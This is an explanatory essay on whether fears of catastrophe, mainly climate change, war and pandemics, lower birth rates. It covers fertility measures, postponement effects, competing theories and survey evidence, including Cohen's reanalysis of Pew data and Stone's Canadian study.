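# Do Beliefs About Catastrophic Risk Change Whether People Have Children?

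## How fear of a catastrophe could change the number of births

Birth rates have fallen in most high-income countries since the financial crisis of 2007–2009. Over the same years many people have told pollsters that climate change, war, pandemics or, more recently, artificial intelligence makes them hesitate to have children. Demographers disagree about how much of the fall, if any, comes from fear of the future.

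The reasons people give for not wanting children may not predict whether they have them. The Population Council's *Societal pessimism and the transition to parenthood* notes that many young people cite the state of the world when they say they do not intend to have children, but that it had been less clear whether they act on this. People who expect the worst may differ from more hopeful people in politics, religion or schooling, any of which can affect family size independently of fear. Births in a given year can also fall sharply because couples postpone having children, even if no couple ends up having fewer.

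### What demographers count

In demography, *fertility* means the number of children people actually have, not their biological ability to have them. A *fertility intention* is a stated plan to have, or not to have, a child, often within a set period such as three years. Intending to have a child is different from wanting one. The demographer Luca Badolato, whose work appears in the Population Reference Bureau's *Why Americans Are Delaying Parenthood*, found that in 2018 about 4 to 6 per cent of Americans aged 15 to 49 wanted a child but did not plan to have one.

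A plan not to have a child predicts the outcome better than a plan to have one, which also depends on a willing partner and conception. *Perceived Economic Uncertainty and Fertility Intentions in Couples* (Matera, Dommermuth and colleagues, 2022) cites Italian research in which people who planned not to have a child almost never had one. Up to half of the American women who intend to have a child, or another child, doubt that they will.

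Newspapers usually quote the *total fertility rate*, the number of children a woman would have if, at every age, she had children at the rate women of that age did in a given year. Statisticians calculate it by adding up that year's birth rates for each age from 15 to 44. The economists Kearney and Levine (2026), in *Is Low Fertility in High-Income Countries Here to Stay?*, put the American rate at 1.62, below the roughly 2.1 that keeps a population stable without immigration.

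A *first-birth rate* is the chance that a childless person has a first child in a given year. If 100,000 childless women are aged 30 in January and 9,000 of them have a baby by December, the first-birth rate at 30 is 9 per cent. *Economic uncertainty and intentions to remain childless*, by Berrington, Kuang and Perelli-Harris, reports that the total fertility rate of England and Wales fell from 1.94 in 2012 to 1.44 in 2023, and that much of the fall came from lower first-birth rates before the age of 30.

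*Completed family size* is the number of children a person has had by the end of the childbearing years. It matters most for the long run, but it takes decades to measure. Women born in 1995, for example, will not reach 44 until 2039. *Postponement* means having a child later than one otherwise would, and it can make the total fertility rate differ greatly from completed family size.

Suppose that in a small country 1,000 women reach each age every year, and each has a first child at 28 and a second at 31. The country has 1,000 first births and 1,000 second births a year. Then in Year 2 everyone becomes afraid of a catastrophe, and every couple who would have had a child that year waits a year. The number of births in later years depends on whether the couples who planned to have children then also wait.

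| Year | Births if all later couples wait a year too | Total fertility rate | Births if only the Year 2 couples wait | Total fertility rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 2.0 | 2,000 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 2.0 | 4,000 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 2.0 | 2,000 | 2.0 |

If later couples also wait a year, women have their children at 29 and 32 from then on, and births never rise to make up for the year without any. If only the Year 2 couples wait, their babies are born in Year 3 along with those already due that year. Either way, every woman has two children, but someone who saw only the Year 2 figures would think people had stopped having children.

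Real delays build up more slowly. If each year's couples wait about five weeks longer than the previous year's, the one-year delay takes ten years to accumulate. Ten years' worth of babies are then born over eleven years, and the total fertility rate is about 1.8 throughout, although every woman still has two children. For this reason, the Council on Contemporary Families' *How Do We Know When Fertility Is Too Low?* (2025) warns against treating the total fertility rate as a forecast of lifetime births while women are moving childbearing into their 30s and 40s.

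People who delay having children may end up with fewer than they wanted, because couples separate, conception gets harder with age, and people sometimes postpone more than once. Kearney and Levine suspect that something like this is happening in the United States. In the Institute for Family Studies' *Fertility Decline Is Broad-Based Across Education Levels* (2026), they compare women born in 1975–1979 with women born ten years later. The share still childless at 35 rose from 27.0 to 34.4 per cent among those with a college degree and from 14.3 to 19.3 per cent among those without one. The younger women could still catch up, but they would need an unusually large number of births in their late 30s and 40s.

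Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, also expect low fertility to last. They caution that policies meant to raise births can change the annual figures a great deal while hardly changing the number of children women have over a lifetime. A scare could presumably lower annual births in the same way, with little effect on lifetime totals. A dip in births after a frightening event is therefore evidence about when people have children, and whether they end up having fewer is unknown until the women reach their 40s.

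### Routes from fear to births

The most direct route is concern for the child's own life. *Climate change narratives and first birth in the UK* (Weychert, Vignoli and colleagues, 2026) links this concern to the economist Gary Becker's argument that parents value how well their children can expect to live as well as how many they have. People who foresee hunger or war lower their estimate of how well a child would live and may decide against having one. It is not obvious how strong the fear must be to have this effect. Someone who puts the yearly chance of a fatal catastrophe at 2 per cent gives a newborn about a 70 per cent chance of reaching 18, other dangers aside; at 1 per cent, the chance is about 83 per cent. Some people would decide against having a child at either level of risk, while others would argue that parents in earlier centuries had children at worse odds. It also matters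 whether the danger looks temporary, because a couple can delay having a child until a war scare passes but cannot wait out a permanent threat.

Guilt about having a child comes from seeing the child as a cause of the harm rather than a victim of it. Weychert and colleagues trace this idea to older worries about overpopulation, and cite a calculation by Wynes and Nicholas (2017) that having one fewer child is among the most effective things an individual can do to cut carbon emissions. The reasoning applies to climate change because each additional person adds to the damage. One more baby does not make nuclear war more likely, so guilt is unlikely to explain a fall in births during a military crisis.

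People who fear a catastrophe might also expect to live fewer years themselves. Parents spend money, lose sleep and interrupt their work early in a child's life, and enjoy the company of a grown son or daughter decades later. Someone who expects to live only fifteen more years would bear nearly all of the burden but get only part of the benefit. That this would reduce births is an inference from how economists describe the choice to have children, not an established effect.

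Fear of a catastrophe could also lower births by making people worry about their income, even if they don't expect the world to end. Wars and epidemics threaten jobs, and people respond to the threat as well as to the loss. *A reflection on economic uncertainty and fertility in Europe* (Vignoli, Guetto and colleagues, 2020) points out that in the recession after the 2007–2009 crisis, Europeans who kept their jobs still worried about layoffs, shorter hours and the value of their homes. People with such worries may sensibly wait until things settle, so the main effect would probably be to delay births. This also makes it harder to tell why births fall in a disaster, since people may fear for their wages while hardly thinking about their lives.

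Fear can also lead people to have children. Vignoli and colleagues describe a theory, due to Friedman and others, that "having a child changes life from uncertain to relatively certain". A woman with poor job prospects gains a recognised role and clear duties when she becomes a mother. Other effects are plausible but not established. A sense that death is near may strengthen the wish to leave somebody behind, and people who think time is short may bring forward a child they had planned for later. Births would then rise at first and fall afterwards, perhaps with no change in completed family size. Since a scare may lead some people to put off or decide against having children and others to have them sooner, a flat birth rate does not prove that it affected nobody's decisions.

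The same couple can feel both pulls. The journalist Anna Louie Sussman describes one such couple in *Why So Few Babies?*, an essay that the New York Times and the Economic Hardship Reporting Project published together in May 2026. Raleigh Rivera and her husband had meant to start trying for a child when she turned 30, in the summer of 2025. They put the plan on hold in a year of fires in Los Angeles, wildfire smoke over her parents' home in Minnesota, and fear that the authorities would single out her Mexican American husband. By April 2026 they had decided to go ahead. Close friends had become pregnant, the couple had found a house in Minneapolis, and they had watched people there support one another when federal immigration forces arrived. Their idea of how they would live with the dangers had changed, though the dangers had not obviously shrunk.

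### An uncertain future or changed priorities

Sussman uses the Riveras to introduce a broader claim about why births are low. She argues that the usual economic explanations fail because births have fallen in countries that have little else in common. Births kept falling in the Nordic countries even though they kept their generous family policies and their economies recovered from the financial crisis. East Asian governments have spent heavily on raising births, with little effect. In her view, these countries share a sense among young people that the future is too uncertain for a commitment as long as parenthood, and she calls this the "vibes theory of demographic decline". The uncertainty extends to rents, job tenure, politics and AI as well as the climate, so fear of outright catastrophe is only one part of it. To explain why earlier dangerous times did not have the same effect, she suggests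 that the 2007–2009 crisis was the first to unfold amid constant digital news, which made people anxious even if they had lost nothing themselves. In *Are falling birthrates a sign that society is waking up*, written for the campaign group Population Connection, Nater (2026) accepts Sussman's explanation and welcomes the fall in births.

Much of this rests on a theory from Vignoli, a demographer at the University of Florence whom Sussman interviewed, and his colleagues. They start from what they call fundamental uncertainty, in which nobody can forecast the effects of a decision with any confidence. The decision to have a child always involves such uncertainty. They argue that most research explains births by the "shadow of the past", meaning a person's education, work history and present relationship, and they want to add the "shadow of the future". For example, a couple with one temporary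 job between them and a rented flat have expectations about things like whether the economy will grow. They also have an imagined future, perhaps a house full of children, that nobody could deduce from their present circumstances. When they connect that future to a chain of steps (a permanent job, then a bigger flat, then a baby), they have what Vignoli and colleagues call a *narrative of the future*. Such a narrative can lead them to put off a child because of uncertainty, or to have one despite it.

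People assemble these stories partly from what parents, friends and the news media tell them, which helps explain some cases where birth rates did not follow economic conditions. Britain had an unstable labour market in the 1980s and 1990s, yet its total fertility rate held at about 1.8. Vignoli and colleagues suggest that young Britons had never expected secure jobs, whereas young Italians worked beside older colleagues who had them and learned to regard a permanent contract as a condition for starting a family. The recession barely affected Norway, but its rate fell from almost 2 in 2009 to 1.53 in 2019. Vignoli and colleagues think traditional economic indicators cannot explain this drop.

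A weakness of the theory is that it can explain a fall in births and a rise equally well, because people may act on uncertainty or in spite of it, unless researchers find out beforehand which story people hold. Vignoli and colleagues propose finding this out through methods such as long interviews and experiments. Vignoli has since found in a laboratory experiment that stories about the economic future alter fertility intentions. Weychert and colleagues have extended the approach from the economy to climate change.

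Kearney and Levine also think that prices and incomes cannot account for the decline, but they draw a different conclusion. In *The Puzzle of Falling US Birth Rates Since the Great Recession* (2022), Kearney, Levine and Pardue found that births had not dropped most in the American states where rents, childcare spending, student debt or the use of long-acting contraceptives had risen most. Births began to fall when the recession began, but they kept falling long after it ended. The economists then grouped women by year of birth. Women born between 1968 and 1982 had similar numbers of children by each age. Those born in 1983–1987 had fewer throughout their 20s and 30s, and those born later have had fewer still at the same ages.

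In *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?*, Kearney and Levine (2025) attribute low fertility to "shifting priorities". They extend Becker's model so that the norms each generation grows up with also shape its choices. In their account, women now expect to have a career, society expects parents to give far more time to each child, religious observance has declined, and a childless life in one's 30s has become more attractive and more acceptable. In a 2023 Pew poll they cite, 71 per cent of American adults called a career they enjoy very or extremely important to a fulfilling life, and 26 per cent said the same of having children. They doubt that money can reverse the trend. By their reading of the research, giving $8,500 to households with women of childbearing age would raise the American total fertility rate by at most 0.07 births per woman.

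The evidence for this account is weak relative to how much it claims to explain. Kearney, Levine and Pardue (2022) called it speculative and found that births had not fallen more in the states where religiosity declined most. Kearney (2026) concedes in *Demographic Headwinds* that economists find broad cultural shifts much harder to document than the effect of a tax credit.

The two sides often cite the same facts. Kearney and Sussman both point to the decline in the Nordic countries, which Kearney takes as a sign of social change that family policy cannot offset. Their figures on education seem to conflict. Sussman cites an estimate by the demographer Lyman Stone that from 2007 to 2016 births fell 12 per cent below projections among American women without college degrees, compared with a 7 per cent drop among women with graduate degrees. She suggests that anxiety about the future may have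 begun to outweigh the appeal of motherhood. Kearney and Levine find a decline in both groups, but by one measure it was steeper among graduates. Between women born in 1975–1979 and those born in 1990–1994, the average number of children by age 30 fell 31 per cent for those with a degree and 17 per cent for those without. Stone's estimate and theirs may both be right, because his covers births over a decade and theirs compares generations.

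Fear could produce the generational pattern if people absorb it while young. A sudden scare reaches women of every age at once, but Sussman argues that people now in their 20s and 30s came of age amid recession and pandemic. Dread absorbed in those years would separate them from older generations. Kearney and Levine don't exclude this explanation, since they list increased uncertainty in the economic and social environment among the forces that may lie behind the change in priorities.

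PRB reports that among childless American women who intended to have children, the share who would be bothered little or not at all if they never did rose from 18 per cent in 2002 to 26 per cent in 2018. The increase came from women under 30. Badolato and his co-authors treat this as one form of uncertainty about family plans, but Kearney and Levine could equally interpret it as a sign that parenthood matters less to young people.

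## The reasons people give for not having children

The simplest way to find out whether fear of the future keeps people from having children is to ask them. Pollsters have done this many times, and the share who report such fears has ranged from under a tenth to nearly everyone. Much of this variation comes from whom the pollsters asked and how they worded the question.

### Whom the pollsters question

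For *The Real Fertility Crisis* (2025), the United Nations Population Fund (UNFPA) and the polling firm YouGov surveyed more than 14,000 adults online in 14 countries, which together hold over 37 per cent of the world's population. They asked respondents what had left them, or would probably leave them, with "fewer children than you initially desired". Respondents could choose as many as they liked from a list of 14 factors and add their own. UNFPA did not ask this of people whose ideal number of children was zero, and it reports the answers of 10,000 people who had children or wanted them.

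Financial limitations were the most common reason, at 39 per cent, followed by unemployment or insecure work at 21 per cent and housing at 19 per cent. Fourteen per cent chose lack of a suitable partner, and the same share chose concerns about the political or social situation, such as wars or pandemics. Nine per cent chose climate change or environmental degradation. UNFPA reports that 19 per cent chose at least one of these last two concerns, which means that about 4 per cent chose both.

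UNFPA (2025) announced these results under a headline that linked falling birth rates to the cost of living, sexist norms and "fear of the future". The country figures give little support to the link with fear. If fear explained much of the difference in birth rates between countries, people in the countries with the lowest rates should mention it more often. South Korea has the lowest total fertility rate of the 14, but only 8 per cent of its respondents chose the political or social situation, compared with 58 per cent who chose money. Thailand has the second-lowest rate and the highest share choosing the political or social situation, 23 per cent. In Sweden that share was 6 per cent. The average is 14 per cent both for the seven countries with the lowest total fertility rates and for the other seven. Fourteen countries are too few to settle much, and fear could still have lowered births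 over time within each of them.

UNFPA's *Young adults want relationships, children and hopeful futures* (2026) describes a later and much larger survey of 108,926 internet users aged 18 to 39 in 73 countries and territories. Of these, 72 per cent rated economic and housing constraints as an important barrier to having children. Two thirds felt somewhat or very positive about the future, although UNFPA adds that conflict and insecurity weighed on many of them. The agency warns that the sample does not represent the population of any country.

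Surveys that focus on the danger produce higher figures. *Climate anxiety in children and young people*, by Hickman, Marks and colleagues in *The Lancet Planetary Health*, reports a survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25, carried out in May and June 2021. They recruited 1,000 people through the market research company Kantar in each of ten countries (Australia, Brazil, Finland, France, India, Nigeria, the Philippines, Portugal, the UK and the US). The news site Earth.com, in *Young people are increasingly anxious over climate change* (2021), reports that 39 per cent said fear of climate change made them hesitant to have children, and that Avaaz, a campaigning organisation, funded the work.

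Thirty-nine per cent is more than four times the share who chose climate change in the UNFPA survey, but the two groups of respondents answered very different questions. UNFPA offered climate change as one of 14 possible factors, alongside money, health and housing. Hickman and colleagues asked about climate change and governments' response to it, so respondents who worried mainly about rent could not say so. Their sample also included teenagers who were many years from deciding whether to have children, and young people who would not have wanted them regardless of climate change. "Hesitant" is also a vague word, since a 17-year-old who feels hesitant about having children may never have any or may have three in her 30s.

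In a study published in 2020, Matthew Schneider-Mayerson and Kit Ling Leong surveyed about 600 Americans who were already taking climate change into account when they thought about having children. Some 96 per cent were very or extremely concerned about how their children, or the children they might have, would fare in a changed climate. Fewer, about 60 per cent, were as concerned about the carbon footprint of having a child. The study helps explain what worries people who already have the climate in mind, but it can't be used to estimate how common these concerns are among the public.

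Other polls ask whether it is a good time to have children, rather than whether respondents plan to have them. International Business Times' *Over 7 in 10 American Gen Zs Say It's A Bad Time* (2026) reports an October 2026 survey by the polling firm SSRS in which more than 70 per cent of Gen Z, the generation born from about 1997, called it a bad time to have children. Millennials were similarly negative. The poll was about the economy, so respondents may have had costs such as nappies in mind, and someone who calls it a bad time may still be having a child.

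### Adults who expect to stay childless

Between 29 April and 19 May 2024, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 770 American adults aged 18 to 49 who had no children and said they were unlikely ever to have any (Minkin, Horowitz and Aragão, 2024, *The Experiences of U.S. Adults Who Don't Have Children*). Of these, 54 per cent said that having children was "not at all likely", and the rest that it was "not too likely". Pew showed them ten items in random order and asked "How much of a reason is each of the following" for their being unlikely to have children. They could call each item a major reason, a minor reason or not a reason. The percentages below are from Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 147 April-May 2024 Final Topline* (2024), and the margin of error is 5.3 percentage points either way.

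| Reason offered | Major reason | Minor reason | Not a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| You just don't want to | 57 | 22 | 21 |
| Want to focus on other things, like job or interests | 44 | 23 | 32 |
| Concerns about the state of the world, other than the environment | 38 | 28 | 34 |
| Can't afford to raise a child | 36 | 24 | 40 |
| Concerns about the environment, including climate change | 26 | 22 | 52 |
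| Haven't found the right partner | 24 | 12 | 63 |
| Don't really like children | 20 | 25 | 55 |
| Negative experiences with own family growing up | 18 | 26 | 56 |
| Infertility or other medical reasons | 13 | 9 | 78 |
| Spouse or partner doesn't want children | 11 | 15 | 74 |

Two thirds of Pew's respondents gave the state of the world at least some weight, and nearly half gave some to the environment. In the UNFPA survey, only 11 per cent of American respondents chose the political or social situation and 7 per cent chose the climate. The two American samples overlap little, because UNFPA left out people who wanted no children and Pew left out everyone who thought they would probably have some. Fear therefore seems to be more common among people who don't expect to become parents. It may have put them off having children, or people who don't want children may find it easier to be pessimistic.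 The question format probably widened the gap as well, because Pew's respondents had to rate every item, while UNFPA's could skip items.

*Fertility Intentions and Outcomes* (2025), a report by the campaign group Population Connection, found the same mixture of reasons in focus groups and a national survey. The most common plan among American non-parents was to have no children, and the reasons included not wanting them, the cost, and worry about the state of the world.

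Pew also questioned 2,542 people aged 50 and over who had never had children. In Pew Research Center's *Reasons adults give for not having children*, their top reason is that it just never happened, and fewer of them than of the younger group cite money, the environment or the state of the world. The older respondents were explaining their past from memory while the younger ones were explaining a plan, so this difference doesn't show that fear has grown from one generation to the next. Some of the younger ones will also change their minds, have children and drop out of the group. The fear is not new either, as Pew Research Center reports that 20 per cent of the over-50s who had never wanted children called the state of the world a major reason. The youngest of them turned 18 in about 1992, so many had made their choice during the Cold War.

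### How often fear is the only reason

Pew's published percentages show how many people chose each reason but not which reasons they chose together. Someone who calls the environment a major reason might have no other objection to parenthood, or might have five. In a blog post, *Most Americans who aren't having children don't want to*, University of Maryland sociologist Philip Cohen (2026) used the 770 individual responses to count how many people who cited the environment were simply "tossing it into a grab-bag of reasons".

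He first reduced the ten reasons to six. Of the people who called the environment a major reason, 93 per cent said the same of the state of the world, so he merged the two into one category of social and environmental issues. He also merged the two items about partners, and combined "just don't want to", "want to focus on other things" and "don't really like children" into a category for not wanting children. Answers within each merged category were closely correlated. Cost, infertility and bad childhood experiences stayed separate.

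Then he counted how many people had given at least one major reason in each category, and how many had given major reasons in that category only. The "don't want" category was by far the most common, with 67 per cent giving a major reason in it and 14.5 per cent giving no major reason outside it. Forty per cent gave a major reason related to social and environmental issues, but only 1.3 per cent of the sample, about ten people, had no other major reason. Similarly, 36 per cent called cost a major reason, but fewer than 1 per cent gave it alone. About half of the people who cited infertility cited nothing else, as one would expect, since infertility alone can prevent someone from having children.

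Cohen found that 82 per cent of those who gave social or environmental issues as a major reason also gave at least one reason from the "don't want" category. Seventy-two per cent said they just didn't want to have children, 64 per cent wanted to focus on other things, and 24 per cent didn't really like children. Excluding everyone who gave a "don't want" reason reduces the share citing social or environmental issues from 40 per cent of the sample to about 7 per cent, or roughly 55 people. The environment alone can account for no more than that, and most of the 55 also gave a major reason of another kind, such as cost or the lack of a partner.

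Finally, Cohen ran a latent class analysis, which sorts people into groups with similar patterns of answers, and found that four groups fitted best. The two largest, which together made up 65 per cent of respondents, both consisted mostly of people who didn't want children. People in one group also cited the state of the world and cost, while those in the other gave few other reasons. Cohen concluded that the environment "is not doing a lot of independent work here", and that cost and fear are secondary explanations for not wanting to raise children.

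Among people who cited social or environmental issues, 82 per cent also gave a "don't want" reason. Two thirds of the whole sample gave such a reason, so a large overlap would be expected even if fear and not wanting children had nothing to do with each other. Calculated from Cohen's figures, the share was about 57 per cent among people who did *not* cite those issues. People who fear for the world are therefore more likely to say that they don't want children, which is also what one would see if the fear had put them off.

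A more basic difficulty with separating the two groups is that "You just don't want to" hardly counts as a reason, since it restates the decision. A woman who would have liked a family, but concluded over ten years of bad news that she wouldn't enjoy raising one, could honestly tell a pollster that she just doesn't want to. Cohen's method would then put her among those for whom fear is secondary. His count shows that few people say they want children and are held back by fear alone, but not how many stopped wanting children because of fear.

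Cohen also cautions that reasons for having no children may differ from reasons for having one instead of two or three, so we can learn little from Pew's respondents about why parents stop at one child. UNFPA's question did cover those parents, and in its survey the two fears combined ranked well behind money.

### What young adults rank above children

If most people who expect to stay childless want other things more, we should be able to find out which things. Kearney, Wilson and Barson (2026), in *Marriage, Children, and Life Priorities*, surveyed 7,975 Americans aged 25 to 45 in June and July 2026 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They asked about attitudes and also gave respondents short descriptions of imaginary lives that varied at random in relationship, children, career, finances and home ownership. This random variation let them compare answers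 for otherwise similar lives with and without children and estimate how much people think children add to life satisfaction.

For people aged 25 to 34 who had never married and had no children, children contributed least to a good life, much less than a fulfilling relationship, a fulfilling career, ample finances or a home of one's own. They thought that having children without a fulfilling relationship made a life worse. These results held for men and women, with and without college degrees, and they fit Kearney and Levine's explanation that "shifting priorities" have lowered birth rates. In contrast, people who had married and had children thought that children made a life better. Kearney and colleagues point out that people who value children may be more likely to have them, or that parents may come to value children once they have them.

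The experiment has an advantage over a list of reasons because nobody has to explain or defend a decision. But it cannot show how fear ranks against other reasons, since none of its five features concerned the state of the world. Kearney and colleagues kept the questionnaire short and devoted most of it to marriage. The explanations they mention at the outset include insecure incomes, housing costs, gender roles, declining religiosity and online pornography, but not climate change or war. They plan a second survey on parenthood.

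Interest in having children differed a great deal by religion and politics. It was lowest among non-religious and liberal women and highest among religious and conservative men. In the United States, liberals also tend to worry more about climate change, so any survey comparing worried and unworried people will partly compare liberals with conservatives.

Researchers can also study how attitudes and plans change together, without asking people for their reasons. *Falling Fertility*, an economics paper from August 2026, uses two international surveys that each ran twice, about ten years apart. Between 2012 and 2022 the ideal number of children people named fell from 2.42 to 2.31, and over a similar period the share who intended to have a child within three years fell from 28 to 21 per cent. The economists estimated how much of each fall was associated with changes in various attitudes. Two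 changes that stood out were a growing belief that children interfere with their parents' freedom and greater acceptance of mothers of young children going out to work.

The fall in the desire for children may be recent, at least in the United States. Bradley, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *What's Behind Declining Birth Rates in the U.S.?*, used a long-running national survey of family life to compare generations of American women at the same ages. They found a sharp fall in the desire for children, but only in Gen Z, the generation in which so many people told SSRS that it is a bad time to have them. Dread absorbed from the news and a liking for freedom could explain this finding equally well.

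### Why a ticked reason is not a cause

A stated reason affects birth rates only if the person would have had a child without it, and none of these surveys established that. UNFPA's wording came closest, because it referred to factors that led people to have fewer children, but its results suggest that respondents interpreted the question loosely. More than half chose an economic barrier, but only 11 per cent of adults of reproductive age expected to have fewer children than they would ideally choose, and only 31 per cent of those over 50 had ended up with fewer. Many others, including 45 per cent of the younger adults, didn't know or wouldn't say. Unless a large share of them were also heading for a smaller family than they wanted, many respondents chose a barrier that they did not expect to reduce the number of children they had.

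Ticking items on a list is easy, and the list can suggest reasons that people might not have thought of themselves. In Pew's survey, the average respondent called nearly three of the ten items major reasons and another two minor ones. If Pew had asked an open question instead, some people who rated the environment as a minor reason would surely not have mentioned it. Pew also placed the item on the state of the world directly after the one on the environment, on the same screen, so thinking about environmental problems may have made people readier to cite the state of the world as well.

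The number of factors people tend to tick also varies from country to country. The UNFPA percentages add up to 272 for Thailand and 104 for Sweden, which means that the average respondent chose 2.7 factors in Thailand and about one in Sweden. Some of this difference must be real, because Swedes have generous family benefits and probably face fewer obstacles. Thais were almost four times as likely as Swedes to choose war, pandemics and politics, but this factor made up 8 per cent of all Thai choices and 6 per cent of all Swedish choices.

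People may also give reasons for a choice that they made on other grounds. A man who decided at 22 that he didn't want children, and who started reading about climate change at 30, can sincerely call the climate a major reason, although it couldn't have influenced his original decision. People may also favour reasons that sound better, such as worrying about the planet rather than wanting more free time. This effect is easy to overstate, because 57 per cent of Pew's respondents were willing to say that they just didn't want children, and a fifth said that they didn't really like them, though they may still have added a more flattering reason.

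Lists of reasons can understate causes too, since people can only report what they know about. Bradley and colleagues found that medical difficulty in conceiving or carrying a child has increased in every generation of American women since the baby boomers. A childless woman of 27 who has never tried to conceive cannot know whether she will have trouble, so she will not tick infertility. Fear could go unreported in a similar way. People who put off children because their friends are doing so may not realise that those friends began to wait out of fear during a war scare or a pandemic.

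The best argument that fear matters is that a reason can change a decision without being the main one. Imagine a couple whose doubts about money are almost enough to stop them from having a child, and whose slight worry about war makes them decide against it. If asked for a major reason, they will correctly say money. Cohen's count would not treat fear as an independent reason for this couple, because fear never appears alone, but they would have had the baby if the war scare had never happened.

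If everyone answered honestly, Cohen's figures mean that fear might have been decisive only for the 1.3 per cent who gave no other major reason, or for all of the 40 per cent who called it a major reason, and possibly for some who called it a minor one. The true number depends on how close these people were to having a child before the fear was added, which nobody asked them.

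## Whether worried people plan fewer children

Stated reasons are only useful if people know what influenced them and will admit it. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking people how worried they are, asking separately how many children they plan, and checking whether the more worried plan fewer. Nearly all of this work concerns climate change, and the results range from a clear negative link between worry and the number of children planned to a weak positive one.

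### Studies that disagree

Arnocky, Dupuis and Stroink (2012) surveyed 139 students, with an average age of 20, for *Environmental concern and fertility intentions among Canadian university students*. The students rated statements such as "I feel my health is threatened by pollution in everyday life" and said how many children they would ideally like. The correlation between worry and the number of children wanted was −0.18, where 0 means no connection and −1 a perfect negative one. Students who were one standard deviation (a typical amount) more worried than average wanted about 0.2 fewer children than the average of 2.4. General concern for the environment had a correlation of only −0.09, which could easily be chance in so small a sample. The students knew before answering that the study was about reproduction and the environment, so some may have made their answers fit together.

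In *Environmental attitudes and fertility desires among US adolescents from 2005–2019*, Rackin, Gemmill and Hartnett (2023) analyzed answers from 34,104 American high school seniors. Students who thought the government should deal with environmental problems even if it meant higher taxes wanted fewer children on average, because fewer of them wanted four or more, not because fewer wanted two or three. Accepting higher taxes is also a political opinion, which someone can hold without being afraid.

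The demographer Elena Bastianelli studied people aged 18 to 40 in Finland, Estonia and Sweden, using a 2021–22 survey that asked whether climate change worried them not at all, somewhat or very much. Very worried people had lower fertility intentions in all three countries, though the link was weaker in Sweden, according to Population Europe's *Research shows connection between climate worries and peoples' decisions not to have*. The link came mainly from childless people who wanted no children, and hardly from people who planned a smaller family. *From conception to care*, a review of research on climate and reproduction by Yopo Díaz, Gómez Aguirre and Watkins (2025), reports that the link was most noticeable among people under 35. Concern for the child's own life would more readily lead people to want no children, rather than fewer, than guilt about emissions would. A couple can cut their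 emissions by having one child instead of two, but that doesn't make the world safer for the one child.

*The role of climate change anxiety in shaping childrearing intentions among people* (Aran, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 441 childless people aged 16 to 44 in British Columbia in 2021, a year of extreme heat and floods there. The researchers measured climate anxiety on a scale from 1 to 5, with items such as finding it hard to concentrate because of climate change. Each extra point was associated with 1.64 times the odds of planning no children, after adjustment for age, income, general distress and other factors. If half of the people at one level of anxiety planned no children, about 62 per cent of those one point higher would. The true multiplier could plausibly be between 1.13 and 2.37. The researchers recruited participants through advertisements on Facebook and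 Instagram, which may have attracted people with strong feelings about the climate.

The main result in the other direction comes from De Rose and Testa's *Climate change and reproductive intentions in Europe* (2013). They used a 2011 survey of the 27 countries then in the European Union to compare concern about climate change with the number of additional children people intended to have. The connection was weak, but where it was statistically significant, more concerned people planned more children. De Rose and Testa suggest that wanting to pass on a healthy environment is compatible with wanting a large family. Reverse causation is also possible, since someone who is planning a family has more reason to care what the world will be like in 2060.

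*Extrinsic and Existential Mortality Risk in Reproductive Decision-Making*, a study of about 300 people, found no clear evidence linking changes in people's desire for a child to their expectations of harm from climate change or their experiences during Covid-19.

Some of this disagreement comes from how researchers measure worry. In the Population Council's *Dimensions of Environmental Attitudes and General Fertility Ideals*, the sociologists Naduni Jayasinghe and Heather Rackin separate concern about the environment, a sense of danger from it, and willingness to pay more or live more modestly to protect it. They compared surveys of American adults from 2010 and 2021. In 2010, concern was the strongest predictor of what people considered the ideal family size, although a modest one. By 2021 it was a weaker predictor, and only the sense of danger was associated with calling a family of one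 child or none ideal. People who were willing to make sacrifices tended to favour two children. These links remained after they accounted for religiosity, political ideology and existing children. Studies that ask only about concern may therefore miss the effect of fear. However, the surveys asked about the ideal for families in general, so people who answered "one" may still have wanted three themselves.

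### How politics and religion can create a link

Suppose that 1,000 left-wing women want 2.0 children on average and 1,000 conservative women want 2.5, and that worry doesn't affect how many children any of them want. If 300 of the left-wing women and 50 of the conservatives are worried about the climate, the worried women will want 2.07 children on average and the others 2.29. Comparing worried and unworried women without accounting for their politics would therefore make it look as if worry lowers the number of children women want by about 0.2.

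Lyman Stone believes that something like this explains the link in Canada. His report *Climate and the Crib* (2023) analyses a 2022 survey of 2,700 Canadian women aged 18 to 44, which the think tank Cardus ran with the Angus Reid Institute, a polling organisation. Cardus, which published the report, works from a Christian perspective, and Stone is a senior fellow there. The women chose from 34 worries that might influence their childbearing plans. Those who chose climate change had an ideal family size of about 1.9 children, compared with 2.5 for the rest, and intended to have about 1.6, compared with 2.0.

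The share of women who said climate worry influenced their plans varied greatly with their vote in the last federal election. It was 38 per cent among Green Party voters, 29 per cent among voters for the left-wing New Democratic Party, 19 per cent among Liberal voters and 5 per cent among Conservative voters. Ideal family size also varied by party, and Conservative voters who worried about the climate wanted more children (2.5) than Liberal voters who did not (2.3). When Stone compared worried and unworried women who had voted for the same party, the differences were not statistically significant for any party. He concluded that the apparent effect of climate worry on fertility "is illusory" and that worry may often be a rationalisation for low or delayed fertility.

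Stone's figures support a weaker conclusion. Worried women had a lower ideal family size in all six parties, by 0.8 children among voters for the Bloc Québécois, which campaigns only in Quebec, and by 0.2 to 0.5 in the other five. If worry and ideal family size were unrelated, the chance of the difference going that way in all six would be 1 in 64. The six gaps average at least 0.35, more than half of the overall gap of 0.6, though politics could still explain most of the link if the largest parties had the smallest gaps. The results are therefore compatible with a real link that Stone's sample was too small to confirm within each party. But voting is a crude measure of someone's outlook. A Conservative voter who worries about the climate is probably less conservative than other Conservative voters, so politics could also account for part of the gap within parties.

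Cardus let women choose climate change only as an influence on their childbearing plans, so women who worried a great deal but had never doubted that they wanted children would not be counted as worried. This would exaggerate the link between worry and low childbearing intentions.

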